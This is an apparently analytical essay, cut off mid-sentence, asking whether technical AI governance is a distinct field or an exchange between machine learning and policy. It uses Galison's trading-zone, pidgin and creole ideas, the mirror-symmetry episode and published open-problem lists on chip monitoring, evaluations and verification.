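# Technical AI governance: a new field or an exchange between machine learning and policy?

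## What technical AI governance is, and what a creole field would be

Technical AI governance is the part of AI policy work that needs engineers, computer scientists and mathematicians. Its practitioners test what AI models can do, design chips that can report how their owners use them, and look for ways to check whether a company or a state has kept a promise about AI. The name is only a few years old. It is still unclear whether the people who do this work form a field of their own or still belong to other fields, chiefly machine learning and public policy, and collaborate temporarily on a shared problem.

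*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) gives the most explicit definition. It defines AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here includes mathematics, engineering, the physical sciences and related fields. If a lawyer and a cryptographer work on the same rule, both are doing AI governance, but only the cryptographer's contribution is technical.

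The authors say this work can serve three functions. It can identify a need for action, as when someone who follows progress in video generation warns a legislature about convincing fakes before they arrive. It can inform a choice. A government that has decided to regulate may still have to choose between a register of models and a duty to disclose, and which works better can depend on technical details that officials do not have. It can also enhance the options by making it possible to enforce a rule that would otherwise be unenforceable. For example, an outside auditor often has only black-box access, meaning she can send a model queries and read the answers but cannot look inside. Better methods for testing under that restriction would make a safety requirement easier to enforce.

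Watermarking shows what happens when the informing function fails. A watermark is a hidden, detectable signal in AI-generated text or images. In the talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) recalled that the idea had been "a massive thing in policymaking circles" a couple of years earlier, while nobody was sure that a watermark could survive a determined attempt to remove it. One way to try is to reword the text, which anyone can do. He also thought that policymakers had not decided what they wanted the watermark for.

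Reuel and colleagues exclude from their definition of technical AI governance work that directly makes AI systems safer, more robust or more capable, which they assign to AI safety and related research. They also exclude governments' own use of AI and the use of AI to defend against harms. But a footnote includes safety measures where they support governance. One of their examples is a model that resists malicious modification, since it would give policymakers another way to prevent misuse. The same engineering could therefore count as safety research or technical governance depending on its purpose, so looking at methods alone is not enough to count the area's members.

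One of three recurring lines of work concerns hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or on AI chips that report on, prove or limit how the chips are used. Training the largest models takes a great deal of specialised hardware, so a regulator with access to these reports would see some of what private developers are doing. Reuel and colleagues point out that an authority could also use these functions against individuals who use the chips for legitimate purposes.

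An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers in evaluation science study whether such tests measure what their designers think they measure, and whether a second team would get the same result. Bucknall noted that the result can change with the version of the model or even the hardware and software that run it, and that the obvious remedy, repeating the test many times, costs money.

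Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or its hardware without having to trust whoever makes the claim. A regulator may want to confirm which data a developer trained on. Before a developer spends time on its own safety practices, it may want to know that its competitors are following the ones they announced.

### From 2018 to 2024

Little of this was prominent when researchers first set out what AI governance should study. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the subject into the technical landscape, AI politics and ideal governance. Most of its questions are about labour displacement, inequality, national power and the danger of a race between states. Dafoe, a political scientist, clearly separated safety researchers, who study how people build AI, from governance researchers, who study the institutions and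 contexts in which people build and use it. According to the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk he gave at CISAC, the work must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise".

The agenda treats technology mostly as something to understand and forecast, except in a short discussion of international agreements. There, Dafoe listed easy, public and rapid verification among the conditions that make cooperation more likely. He judged that AI looked less promising than other domains on this point, but hoped that "creative technical possibilities" might help. Much of technical AI governance later became a search for such possibilities, though Dafoe gave them only half a sentence in 2018. The wider subject was also new, and Dafoe (2018), in *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, described AI governance as "in its infancy".

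Two years later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) expanded that half sentence into a long report, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They began with the complaint that AI companies had adopted many ethics principles that outsiders had no way to check. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. This is a looser standard than formal verification in computer science, which aims for mathematical proof. Their ten recommendations include third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to find out how a system could fail or be misused), security features for AI chips, and a very precise measurement of the computing power used in a single project.

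The report, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019, already covers much of today's subject matter. It also shows a particular way of working, in which people contribute what they know from their own fields. Its 59 authors came from OpenAI, Intel, the RAND Corporation, several universities and elsewhere, and they say they concentrated on mechanisms in which they had expertise.

In 2023 governments began to ask for testing of AI models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November, AI companies and the British government agreed on voluntary commitments in which model evaluations and red teaming played a central part. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced systems and advises on their risks. A US executive order that autumn, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most compute-intensive models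 to share their red-teaming results with the federal government. These measures all relied on testing methods that Reuel and colleagues would soon describe as, for some purposes, "more an art than a science".

Their paper first circulated in July 2024 and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025. In it, they said they were introducing "the field of technical AI governance" and organized its open problems on a grid of capacities (such as access or verification) and targets (such as data or chips). According to Bucknall, people were already talking about the new area, and he and his co-authors tried to map it. Declaring a field doesn't ensure that researchers will work within it, and the best vocabulary for discussing whether they do comes from the history of physics.

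### Trading zones, pidgins and creoles

In *Trading Zone*, an excerpt from his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Peter Galison asks how twentieth-century physicists from different specialties could work together. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders made radar sets and particle detectors together, even though they had separate journals and conferences and often disagreed about what exists and what counts as evidence for it. The philosophy of science of the time implied that they should hardly have been able to talk to each other.

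Galison found his answer in anthropologists' accounts of trade. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner, bringing other notes with it. The landowners who ran the shops saw money as neutral capital. A peasant could still buy eggs from a landowner, because the two agreed on how to make the exchange and did not need to agree on what money is. A trading zone is a setting like this, where groups with different aims and concepts coordinate on limited tasks without agreeing on what the tasks mean.

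Galison borrowed a scale from linguistics to describe the language that traders develop when they keep meeting. The scale starts with jargon, a few terms for a specific function. A pidgin is a simplified contact language that people build from at least two existing languages and nobody speaks natively. His example from physics is a pair of textbooks by James Bjorken and Sidney Drell. The first volume, written for readers who included experimenters, gives rules for calculating how particles scatter and leaves out most of the proofs, which the second volume supplies for theorists. Even the basic object, ψ, changes from the wave function of a single particle in the first volume to an operator that can create and destroy particles at any point in space and time in the second. Both groups of readers can still calculate how an electron bounces off a positron and compare results. Galison called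 the first volume an attempt at a stable pidgin.

A creole is a pidgin that its speakers have extended until it can serve as "a reasonably stable native language". Its vocabulary and grammar grow along the way, but it differs from a pidgin in having native speakers. Under the convention Galison follows, linguists do not call a language a pidgin if even a small group has it as a mother tongue.

He illustrates how a pidgin grows with Police Motu, from what is now Papua New Guinea. The Motu, a coastal people, traded pots and sea products over a wide area and used a simplified form of their language with their partners. From the 1870s, Europeans and other newcomers picked it up. After the British established colonial rule, their police, who were often not native speakers of Motu, adopted the simplified language and expanded it until they could use it for administration. Prisoners, many of them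 men of high standing in their villages, brought it home and added to its prestige.

Linguists who know the language give a more complicated account. Dutton and Brown (1977), in *The Language Itself*, confirmed the part that policemen and released convicts played, but found that the Motu had used several contact languages, or several varieties of one. The only surviving record of the variety spoken on the long voyages to the Gulf of Papua is a list of 182 words, about 87 per cent of them from the trading partners' side. Dutton and Brown could not say with confidence whether the police language continued any of these varieties. Their best guess was that it kept the structure of the voyagers' trade language but replaced the vocabulary with Motu words.

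Police Motu's later history matters more for the metaphor. Now called Hiri Motu, it became the main common language of much of Papua, and some children grow up speaking it. But it is still a second language for most of its speakers, according to Volker's *Do PNG's creole language follow a 'bioprogram'?*. Early policemen often married local women and spoke it at home, but their children usually grew up near their mothers' relatives and went on speaking their mothers' languages. Families that speak only Hiri Motu at home came much later and remain a small minority.

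Galison does not claim that Police Motu had fully become a creole, so this does not refute him. His example is still useful because it shows that a contact language can acquire grammar, official backing and prestige, and stay in use for a century, with hardly any native speakers. Likewise, a rich working vocabulary for AI chips and evaluations would not by itself be a creole, even if governments had adopted it. A doctoral student who writes about chip monitoring, but whose supervisor, examiners and likely employers all belong to computer science, is roughly in the position of the policeman's child.

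Galison describes how physicists and engineers developed radar at MIT's Radiation Laboratory during the Second World War. The theorist Julian Schwinger spent those years learning to think like an electrical engineer. When a component's physics was too complicated to calculate, the engineers replaced it on paper with a simple circuit that gave the same outputs. After the war, Schwinger returned to fundamental theory and took the same approach to quantum electrodynamics, representing its unmanageable high-energy details with a few parameters. He had benefited from the exchange with engineers while remaining a theorist.

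Meanwhile, others turned the laboratory's methods for assembling and testing circuits into courses. Students could grow up "in" microwave electronics, with no attachment to field theory or traditional radio engineering. "The pidgin has become a creole", Galison wrote. Both outcomes came from the same building in the same few years, and the creole needed teachers, a syllabus and a supply of beginners.

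A creole needs people who grow up speaking it. In technical AI governance, the equivalent would be people whose training or first research job was in the area itself. They can be called native practitioners, and how to look for them is a separate question of method.

Galison conjectured that a pidgin is more likely to last if three or more languages feed into it, because no single parent group can then easily absorb it again. Technical AI governance would do well by this standard, since it draws on computer security, hardware engineering and arms control as well as machine learning and policy. But Galison himself called the idea speculative, and his later examples don't help much in estimating the odds that an exchange will become a creole. In notes on one of his talks, Joho the Blog's *Berkman Lunch* (2007) lists nanotechnology, string theory and computer simulation as new trading zones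 that had each gone from jargon through pidgin to creole. The list includes only successful cases, so it doesn't show how many exchanges stopped at the pidgin.

The alternative is a rotating exchange, in which specialists come from a parent field, work jointly for a while, and then return or move on to something else. This can be a good outcome. Galison's main thesis is that physics owes its strength to its disunity, and he describes approvingly how Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, kept theorists and experimenters distinct and brought them together at a joint seminar every Friday. Rotation also helps specialists keep their expertise current in a subject that moves as fast as AI. A chip designer who spends ten years writing policy papers will probably lose much of their expertise in chip design.

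Some of what the area's founders have written fits this picture rather well. Reuel and colleagues address their paper to technical researchers who want to apply their existing expertise to policy, and they sort its problems by the reader's background, from cryptography to hardware engineering. Bucknall describes setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, as a conversation between experts and officials. The experts propose ways of counting the computation, the officials see which models each way would cover and reply that they want only a handful, and the experts revise their proposals. He also mentions that a government can get the expertise it needs by calling on outsiders or by building it in-house, as the AI safety institutes have done.

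The difference between an exchange and a new field starts to show in the in-house route. A machine learning researcher who spends two years at an institute and then returns to a company or a university has taken part in an exchange. If the institute also hires graduates who have never worked anywhere else, and they stay in this kind of work and train the next intake, it is doing what the radar courses did for microwave electronics.

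## How to tell a new field from a rotating exchange of experts

Most organisations both train their own people and borrow specialists from elsewhere, so a choice between "field" and "exchange" is too coarse. Technical AI governance could end up organised in at least five ways.

Technical AI governance could become one creole, in which a chip-monitoring researcher and an evaluation researcher have similar training, read each other's papers and could plausibly swap jobs. It could become several creoles, if evaluation science and verification each developed their own graduates and journals and shared little beyond a label. It could remain a pidgin without native practitioners, which would make the rotating exchange permanent. The parent fields could absorb it, so that testing models becomes ordinary machine learning and chip reporting becomes ordinary hardware security. Or it could become a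 licensed profession like financial auditing, with examinations, standards and legal liability. A profession has natives too, since auditors often enter straight from university and stay for life, but most of them apply methods that someone else has approved instead of choosing their own questions as researchers do.

None of these is inevitable. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison describes failures, which his list of successful trading zones left out. Biochemistry became a science that people can "grow up in", but "neutronics", which nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build after 1945, more or less disappeared. So did iatrogenics, whose creators wanted to combine Newtonian mechanics with physiology. The specialists in such cases presumably return to their parent fields, so these cases can be classed as absorption here.

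Galison also limits the idea to exchanges between distinct groups, each with skills, values and standards of proof that tend to go together. He thinks it is wrong to describe Lord Kelvin as trading between theory and experiment, because Kelvin can't be classed as either a theorist or an experimenter. Machine learning and public policy fairly clearly meet this condition, since their members train in different departments and judge arguments differently.

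### Six tests

Published lists of problems are a good place to start. One can count the later papers on a listed problem by people who did not write the list, and note which fields those people come from. If several parent fields work on a question that none of them would have posed alone, that is evidence for a pidgin or a creole. If the papers on chips and the papers on evaluations never cite each other, several creoles are more likely than one. If machine learning were absorbing the work, ordinary machine learning papers would solve the problems without mentioning governance.

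A new label can cover old work. Computer security researchers were building hardware that proves which software it is running well before anyone wanted it for AI agreements. Relabelling that work as technical AI governance makes the field look larger without adding any research. One test is therefore whether the researchers would have done anything differently without the label.

To compare vocabulary, one can count the terms that both technical and policy writers use, then check whether both groups mean the same thing by them. The second step matters more. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes how amateurs, professionals and administrators cooperated in the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, partly by relying on "boundary objects", which are adaptable enough to suit different viewpoints and robust enough to keep an identity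 across them. A word can work the same way, and two groups may share it for years because it hides a disagreement.

Galison compares boundary objects to a list of words without a syntax, and points out that the museum's collections never became a field. A long glossary is therefore weak evidence of a new field. A pidgin needs rules for combining its terms, so that an engineer and an official who start from the same statement draw the same conclusion. In a creole, newcomers learn those rules from textbooks written for them. If a standards body sets the definitions and practitioners can lose their licences for not following them, the result is closer to a profession.

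Another test is to count the methods that people devised for this work and that other teams have reused. If chip, evaluation and verification researchers all need the same methods, that is evidence for one creole. If each group has its own, that is evidence for several creoles, and if the groups borrow their methods unchanged from other fields, that is evidence for a pidgin or absorption. The count may be too high, because a method that seems new may be a standard one applied to a new object. It may also be too low, because a parent field may take over a real invention, as happened when Schwinger brought the radar engineers' circuit method into theoretical physics.

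Venues are the easiest evidence to count and probably the easiest to overrate. Galison treats separate journals, conferences, summer schools and doctorates as marks of a distinct community, but a community can have its own meetings without being a discipline. One of his examples is the World Conference of the International Nuclear Target Development Society, whose members make beryllium plates. A workshop may not have a community behind it, since one organiser with a grant can fill a room once. Better evidence is how many participants return in later years, how many publish with people they met there, and whether the event survives a change of organiser. A low count of venues can also mislead, because the early members of a hybrid field often publish in their parent fields' journals.

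The test of people comes closest to the definition of a creole. It involves finding out how many practitioners are natives, who supervised them, and where they went next. Natives who stay and train others suggest a creole, or a profession if they also need a licence, while short spells suggest a rotating exchange. Job changes alone prove little. Postdoctoral researchers in particle physics, for example, are expected to move between laboratories, but they remain particle physicists throughout. Counting only the people visible in the area today is also misleading, because it leaves out everyone who tried it and left.

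The last test is who controls the agenda. One can compare how much of the work researchers proposed themselves with how much a government or company commissioned, and check who decides when an answer is good enough. If practitioners decide, that is evidence for a creole. If customers decide, the work may still be a service that specialists from the parent fields provide, and if a regulator prescribes the whole procedure, a profession is more likely. But researchers often persuade funders to request work the researchers had already planned. A government call for proposals may look like outside control when it repeats a list that the applicants wrote, so it helps to compare the dates of the call and the list.

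The tests don't add up to a total score. If the question is whether a creole exists, passing five other tests would not make up for having no natives. The tests of problems, vocabulary and methods are the most useful for telling one creole from several, and the agenda test is the most useful for telling a research field from a profession.

### One number in string theory and geometry

Galison's example of string theorists and algebraic geometers illustrates the tests. String theory requires ten dimensions, six of which must be curled up too small to see. One candidate for their shape is the quintic threefold, the set of solutions to one equation of degree five in five variables. Geometers studied it for their own reason. They wanted to know how many rational curves of each degree it contains, starting with straight lines (degree one), conics (degree two) and cubics (degree three). Rational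 curves are those that polynomials in a single parameter can trace out.

*Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) gives a rough count of unknowns to show why the answer should be finite. Five polynomials of degree d describe a curve, with d + 1 coefficients each, or 5(d + 1) in all. Four of these only rescale the coordinates or relabel the parameter, which doesn't change the curve, so 5d + 1 unknowns remain. Keeping the curve inside the quintic imposes the same number of conditions.

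Finding the actual numbers was much harder. Geometers had long known that a general quintic contains 2,875 lines. Galison says they found the number of conics, 609,250, only in 1986. He credits Joe Harris, but the mathematician David Morrison credits Katz. Two Norwegian mathematicians, Ellingsrud and Strømme, then tried to count the cubics with a cheap computer.

Meanwhile the physicists Candelas, de la Ossa, Green and Parkes reached the same problem by way of mirror symmetry. This is a relation between two differently shaped spaces on which string theory gives the same physics, so that a hard quantum calculation on one becomes a classical calculation on the other. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, gives their formula:

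5 + Σ n_d · d³ · q^d / (1 − q^d)

Here n_d is the number of curves of degree d, and q is a variable whose powers track the degree. The mirror calculation gave the series 5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + …. Lines contribute again at every higher power, so the coefficient of q² must equal n₁ + 8n₂. Subtracting n₁ = 2,875 and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, which matches the geometers' number of conics. The coefficient of q³ is n₁ + 27n₃, and the same method gave n₃ = 317,206,375, whereas Ellingsrud and Strømme had obtained 2,682,549,425.

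At this point the exchange only narrowly passed the test of problems, because there was one question that both groups could state and each could answer without the other's help. It failed the test of vocabulary, because each group found nearly everything about the other's approach incomprehensible. Even n_d, the number they both computed, had two meanings. Rickles notes that it counts curves for a mathematician, while for a physicist it is an "instanton number", which describes a quantum correction.

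The Norwegians then found an error in their program, and their corrected result agreed with the physicists'. Galison dates this to 1990, but it may have been later. *Mirror Symmetry and Rational Curves on Quintic Threefolds* (Morrison 1992), a guide for mathematicians dated July 1991, still contains a sentence about "difficulties" with n₃, followed by "Not any more!!" The agreement gave the geometers a reason to learn methods they had tried to dismiss, but they still had to learn them.

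Joint venues for mirror symmetry came quickly. *Topological Mirrors and Quantum Rings* (Vafa, 1991) is a talk from a March 1991 conference on the subject in Berkeley, and Morrison (1996), in *Mathematical Aspects of Mirror Symmetry*, recommends the volume from a 1991 conference there and its successor. If the date on Morrison's guide is a fair indication, people from the two sides may have been meeting before they agreed on the number. A successor volume is better evidence for the venues test than a single conference, but neither shows how many people came back.

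The guide is evidence of a pidgin. Morrison found the physicists' calculation "generally quite difficult to follow for mathematicians", so he restated it in terms familiar to geometers. He left out some of the physical arguments and warned that his version might be "less convincing to physicists". He also wrote that the case for the formula had a "rather numerological flavor". The physicists had only a rough derivation, and much of their confidence came from the divisions, which kept producing whole numbers. The guide appeared in 1993 in a journal of the American Mathematical Society, so a count of specialist venues would have missed it.

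Methods took longer to develop. A footnote in *Mirror Manifolds in Higher Dimension* reports that Ellingsrud and Strømme had checked some further predictions about cubics, so the two sides now had a routine for testing each other's work. According to *Adventures in algebraic geometry*, Givental proved the physicists' original statement about the quintic in 1996, and a later branch, homological mirror symmetry, is still very active. The exchange clearly passes the test, because it produced mathematics that outlasted the dispute.

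Joint papers and graduate programmes also followed, and within a few years, Galison writes, the two sides were debating whether to train scientists who could move between mathematics and physics. Joint papers count towards the tests of methods and vocabulary but are weak evidence on people. A graduate programme can meet the test on people only if its graduates stay in the hybrid area, and Galison gives no numbers for those who did. Morrison himself was an immigrant to the area, having trained in mathematics before holding a chair in both subjects.

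No government or company was ordering results, so researchers controlled the agenda. But Galison attributes the exchange to the "separate — and quite different — ambitions" of the two sides, so the parent fields set its direction at first. Someone who applied the tests in 1993 would have had good reason to conclude that the exchange had a pidgin that worked well, and to leave open whether it had natives.

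### Exchanges that work without a new language

A pidgin may meet all its users' needs without ever becoming a creole. Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman classify trading zones by whether the groups cooperate freely or under pressure, and whether their cultures merge or stay different. *Conceptual development in interdisciplinary research* explains that only one of the four resulting types, the inter-language trading zone, has a full creole as its ideal end.

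In an enforced trading zone, an elite has expertise that the other participants cannot examine. A regulator would be in such a zone if it had to accept a company's test scores without being able to question them. In a subversive zone, one group's language overwhelms the other's, as might happen if officials came to judge AI policy entirely by the standards of machine learning. In a fractionated zone, the remaining type, people cooperate willingly and keep their own cultures.

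Boundary objects are one way to run a fractionated zone. Another is interactional expertise, which a review in American Scientist describes as the ability to "talk the talk" without being able to "walk the walk". Collins learned to discuss gravitational waves well enough to pass for an expert, though he could not do the experiments or the mathematics. An official with this fluency could question an evaluation team competently without joining it.

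Galison gives a policy example from Boyd Fuller's research on water disputes in the Everglades. Regulators, tribal groups, environmentalists and farming interests clashed badly in some of their early meetings, and their values remained irreconcilable. They were still able to negotiate over a limited set of recommendations for managing the water without founding a new discipline. By the same reasoning, a finding that technical AI governance has few natives would show that it is an exchange rather than a new field, but not that its advice is poor or that governments should stop asking for it.

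### What three years can show

Three years is arguably too short to judge a field. A student who began a doctorate in late 2023 may well still be writing it in October 2026, and hardly anyone could have finished one, found a post and supervised a student. Even the string theorists and geometers, who worked in established departments, waited about five years for Givental's proof. Counting from the 2019 workshop that led to the report by Brundage and colleagues adds four years, but few people were training in the area then under any name.

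The objection is strongest against the test of people, especially the questions of who stays and who teaches. We can already see first jobs, doctoral topics, supervisors' departments and early departures. Three years are also enough to see whether outsiders have taken up the published problems, whether a second team can reproduce a method, whether a workshop has met more than once, and who has funded the work. Mirror symmetry had a conference within about a year of the disputed calculation, so a complete lack of recurring venues by now would be some evidence against a creole. That evidence would be weak, because the geometers and physicists had the unusual advantage of a single number that both sides could calculate independently, and few questions in AI governance can be checked that way.

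A short record is better evidence against the claim that a creole already exists than against the claim that one is forming. We also can't tell from it whether an exchange would survive a loss of outside demand. Some Korean-English pidgins worked well enough during the Korean War but, as Galison notes, vanished when the fighting stopped. Technical AI governance has so far developed while governments and AI companies wanted its results, so nobody has yet seen how many of its practitioners would stay if that demand ended.

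## The problem lists: who wrote them and who works from them

Reuel and colleagues list 101 example research questions, grouped into 38 problem areas. If technical AI governance has its own questions that outsiders take up, their list is a good place to look for them. Others have since published lists partly on the same model.

### A grid of capacities and targets

The list has six capacities that people need to govern AI. Assessment means evaluating AI systems and their effects. Access means being able to interact with a system, including its internals, and to get data about it without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Verification means checking claims about a system, and security means protecting its components from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Operationalization means turning principles and legal requirements into procedures and technical standards. Ecosystem monitoring means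 tracking how AI is developing, who is involved and what the effects are.

"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" pairs each of the first four capacities with four targets: data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment (the use of AI systems in real settings). This gives 16 cells with one to three problem areas each. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across all the targets and add six more areas. Security has the most areas, with ten.

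Some of the capacities differ only slightly. An auditor who tries to find out what data a developer used is doing assessment, while one who checks a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset is doing verification. The paper acknowledges that its capacities overlap and don't cover everything.

In an appendix, they describe how they arrived at the grid. They searched Google Scholar and SSRN, a repository used mainly by social scientists, for papers that combined "technical" with AI and governance or regulation. Judging by titles and abstracts, they found no relevant papers. Such work probably existed without the label, since Brundage and colleagues had covered many of the same topics in 2020. They then dropped the word "technical", compared the aims of existing regulation with what engineers could do, and used the gaps to draft a list of capacities and problems.

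Five experts criticised the draft, and the authors added the targets in response. More than 30 researchers and practitioners, including the authors, then refined the categories in interviews and focus groups. Finally, the authors compared their classification with earlier ones, including Dafoe's 2018 agenda, and concluded that it had a place for every major challenge with a possible technical component.

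The paper concedes that there is no ground truth to test its taxonomy against. The interviews aren't much of an independent check, because some interviewees also signed the paper. The list is good evidence of what a well-connected group thought important in 2024, but weaker evidence that these are the right problems.

### From a reporting rule to a research question

Workload classification shows how a policy need becomes a research question. The US executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. To check whether the reports are complete, someone must be able to distinguish training runs from other uses of the same chips, such as inference (running a finished model to answer queries) or climate simulation.

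Cloud companies already collect general data about their customers' workloads. Reuel and colleagues ask whether anyone can use this data to classify a workload reliably as training, inference or unrelated to AI, while protecting the customer's privacy. They also ask how to keep the classification accurate when a customer tries to defeat it.

An engineer can work on these questions without having a view on whether 10²⁶ is the right number, or whether governments should monitor training at all. This is the kind of limited agreement that Galison found in trading zones. It also let research on workload classification continue after President Trump revoked the order, three months before the journal version of the list appeared. Proposed international agreements gave the research a new justification.

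Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Training includes a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer. This extra work uses energy, so it is hard to hide completely. Their classifier, built from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

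A chip's owner could falsify those readings if they control the software that reports them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings, including recordings of models the classifier was not trained on. When both teams disguised the training, detection fell considerably in the hardest cases, although Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the loss by adding a rule.

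These are good results on the question as listed, at least in small-scale tests, but policymakers may no longer need the answer by the time researchers find it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the boundary between training and inference may stop being useful to regulators as models gain more of their capability from computation at the time of use. The two kinds of work may also become harder to tell apart with a classifier.

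### Who the list addresses, and who wrote it

Reuel and colleagues' guide for readers from different backgrounds lists some areas more than once, so the counts below add up to more than 38.

| Reader's background | Problem areas suggested | Capacity with the most areas |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning theory | 24 | Assessment and security (7 each) |
| Cryptography | 17 | Verification (6) |
| Applied machine learning | 12 | Assessment (4) |
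| Hardware engineering | 11 | Security (5) |
| Software engineering | 8 | Assessment (4) |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | Security (4) |
| Mathematics and statistics | 4 | Assessment and ecosystem monitoring (2 each) |

The guide has no row for people who trained in technical AI governance. It is for people coming from the parent fields. The policy brief attached to the paper likewise recommends that funders support research "drawing on established expertise in adjacent fields". This counts against a creole having existed in 2024, but it isn't conclusive. A paper meant to recruit outsiders would naturally address them, and a small group of people trained in the field could have existed without needing a guide.

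The guide also has no row for lawyers, economists or political scientists. It suggests even the area about translating governance goals into policies and requirements to readers from applied machine learning. Elsewhere the paper says that many of the problems need collaboration with policymakers and civil society, but a lawyer would have to work out for herself where she could help.

The guide lists 25 of the 38 areas under at least two backgrounds, or 24 if the two kinds of machine learning count as one. That is some evidence that the problems don't belong neatly to the parent fields. But a cryptographer and a hardware engineer can work on separate pieces of the same area for years without meeting, so the guide can only show where an exchange would be useful.

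If one parent field were to absorb technical AI governance, machine learning would be the obvious candidate, because 29 of the 38 areas appear under one or both of its rows. The main exception is work on chips, which accounts for four of the six areas that appear only under other backgrounds: verifying where a chip is, using hardware for security, protecting it from tampering, and enforcing limits on its use. Machine learning researchers could plausibly take over evaluation and leave the hardware work to specialists in computer security and hardware engineering.

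The authors are a more mixed group than the readers they address. Of the 33 on the journal version, 19 list a university, including Andrew Trask, who lists both Oxford and OpenMined. Of the other 14, eight work at governance or policy institutes (one of them also at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal), three at AI companies or their research arms, two at small research organisations, and one independently. Nobody lists a government body, a standards organisation or a chip maker, whereas the 2020 paper by Brundage and colleagues had at least one author from Intel.

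The group is also fairly concentrated, with 17 people, just over half of the list, at three institutions. Seven authors list Stanford and six, including Trask, list Oxford. Four more are at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation where Bucknall did his share of the work before moving to Oxford. Affiliations don't show what anyone trained in. An author at a policy institute may well have a doctorate in computer science, so the count leaves open whether any of the founders were natives of the field.

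### A list modelled on safety standards

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) started from risk management as other industries practise it. They divided the process into five stages, taken largely from the international standard ISO 31000: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each stage, they reviewed the literature, asked what frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems) changes, and listed what remained unresolved.

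One of their examples concerns how much risk to accept. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues ask how developers could tie their criteria to actual harms, and they want standards bodies and affected members of the public to help answer.

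The lists give every problem a type and name who should work on it. Some problems reflect a lack of scientific or technical consensus, some a conflict with established risk management, and some a failure to implement what people already agree on. Of the 19 problems under planning and mitigation, the lists attribute only two to a lack of consensus, ten to a conflict with established practice, and seven to poor implementation. They name AI developers among those who should act on 18 of the 19.

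Reuel and colleagues mostly ask for tools that do not exist yet or are too weak, and they expect researchers to build them. Ziosi and colleagues think much of the difficulty is getting companies to adapt methods that safety engineers already use. Their list would suit a profession, with standards and named people responsible for following them, at least as well as it would suit a research field.

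The lists agree in several places. Both include the problem of what to conclude when a test finds no dangerous ability in a model. Reuel and colleagues point out that the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out, and they ask how to measure whether an evaluation was thorough. Ziosi and colleagues ask how a company should weigh partial or negative evidence when it decides whether to accept a risk. A test designer and a risk manager could each recognise the other's question, which makes this a promising subject for an exchange. Both groups also find that reporting of AI incidents is incomplete, and that it is hard to build safeguards into a model that last when users modify it.

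The two lists differ most on hardware. Compute is one of the four targets in the earlier list, while none of the section headings in the later one mentions chips or computing power. Ziosi and colleagues do include monitoring hardware activity among several ways to watch a system in use. This limited coverage makes sense given their focus on what organisations should do about their own systems. But a newcomer who learned the subject from their list alone would be poorly prepared for work on chip verification, and courses based on the two lists would probably produce two groups of specialists.

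The agreement between them is also less independent than it looks. Ziosi and colleagues name four recent lists that take a similar approach to their own list on risk management: Reuel and colleagues' paper, and lists by Barez and colleagues on machine unlearning (removing knowledge or abilities from a trained model), by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues on models whose weights anyone can download, and by Sharkey and colleagues. Stephen Casper of MIT helped to write at least three of the four, as well as the risk management list. Four of the 19 people who wrote the unlearning list had also co-written Reuel and colleagues' paper. A problem may therefore recur across the lists because the same people keep noticing it.

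Ziosi and colleagues cite David Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems as an older precedent. The comparison is a little misleading, because Hilbert wrote for mathematicians, who already had departments, journals and a shared idea of what would count as a solution. Most problems in AI governance still have no agreed standard for a solution, so two groups can work on the same listed question and disagree about whether either has answered it.

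### Citing a list and working from it

A researcher may cite a list without taking anything from it. The clearest sign that researchers are working from a list would be a paper whose authors name a listed problem and say they set out to solve it. The citations in the two papers on workload classification fall far short of this.

Gargiulo and Kulp cite Reuel and colleagues once in the main text, in their opening sentence, along with three other works. They describe all four as proposals to regulate large-scale training that depend on a verifier's ability to tell what a cluster of chips is doing. That description isn't quite accurate, because Reuel and colleagues say they take no position on whether the governance proposals they discuss are desirable. Gargiulo and Kulp don't say that their problem came from the list, so the citation is background and shouldn't count as evidence that they worked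 from it.

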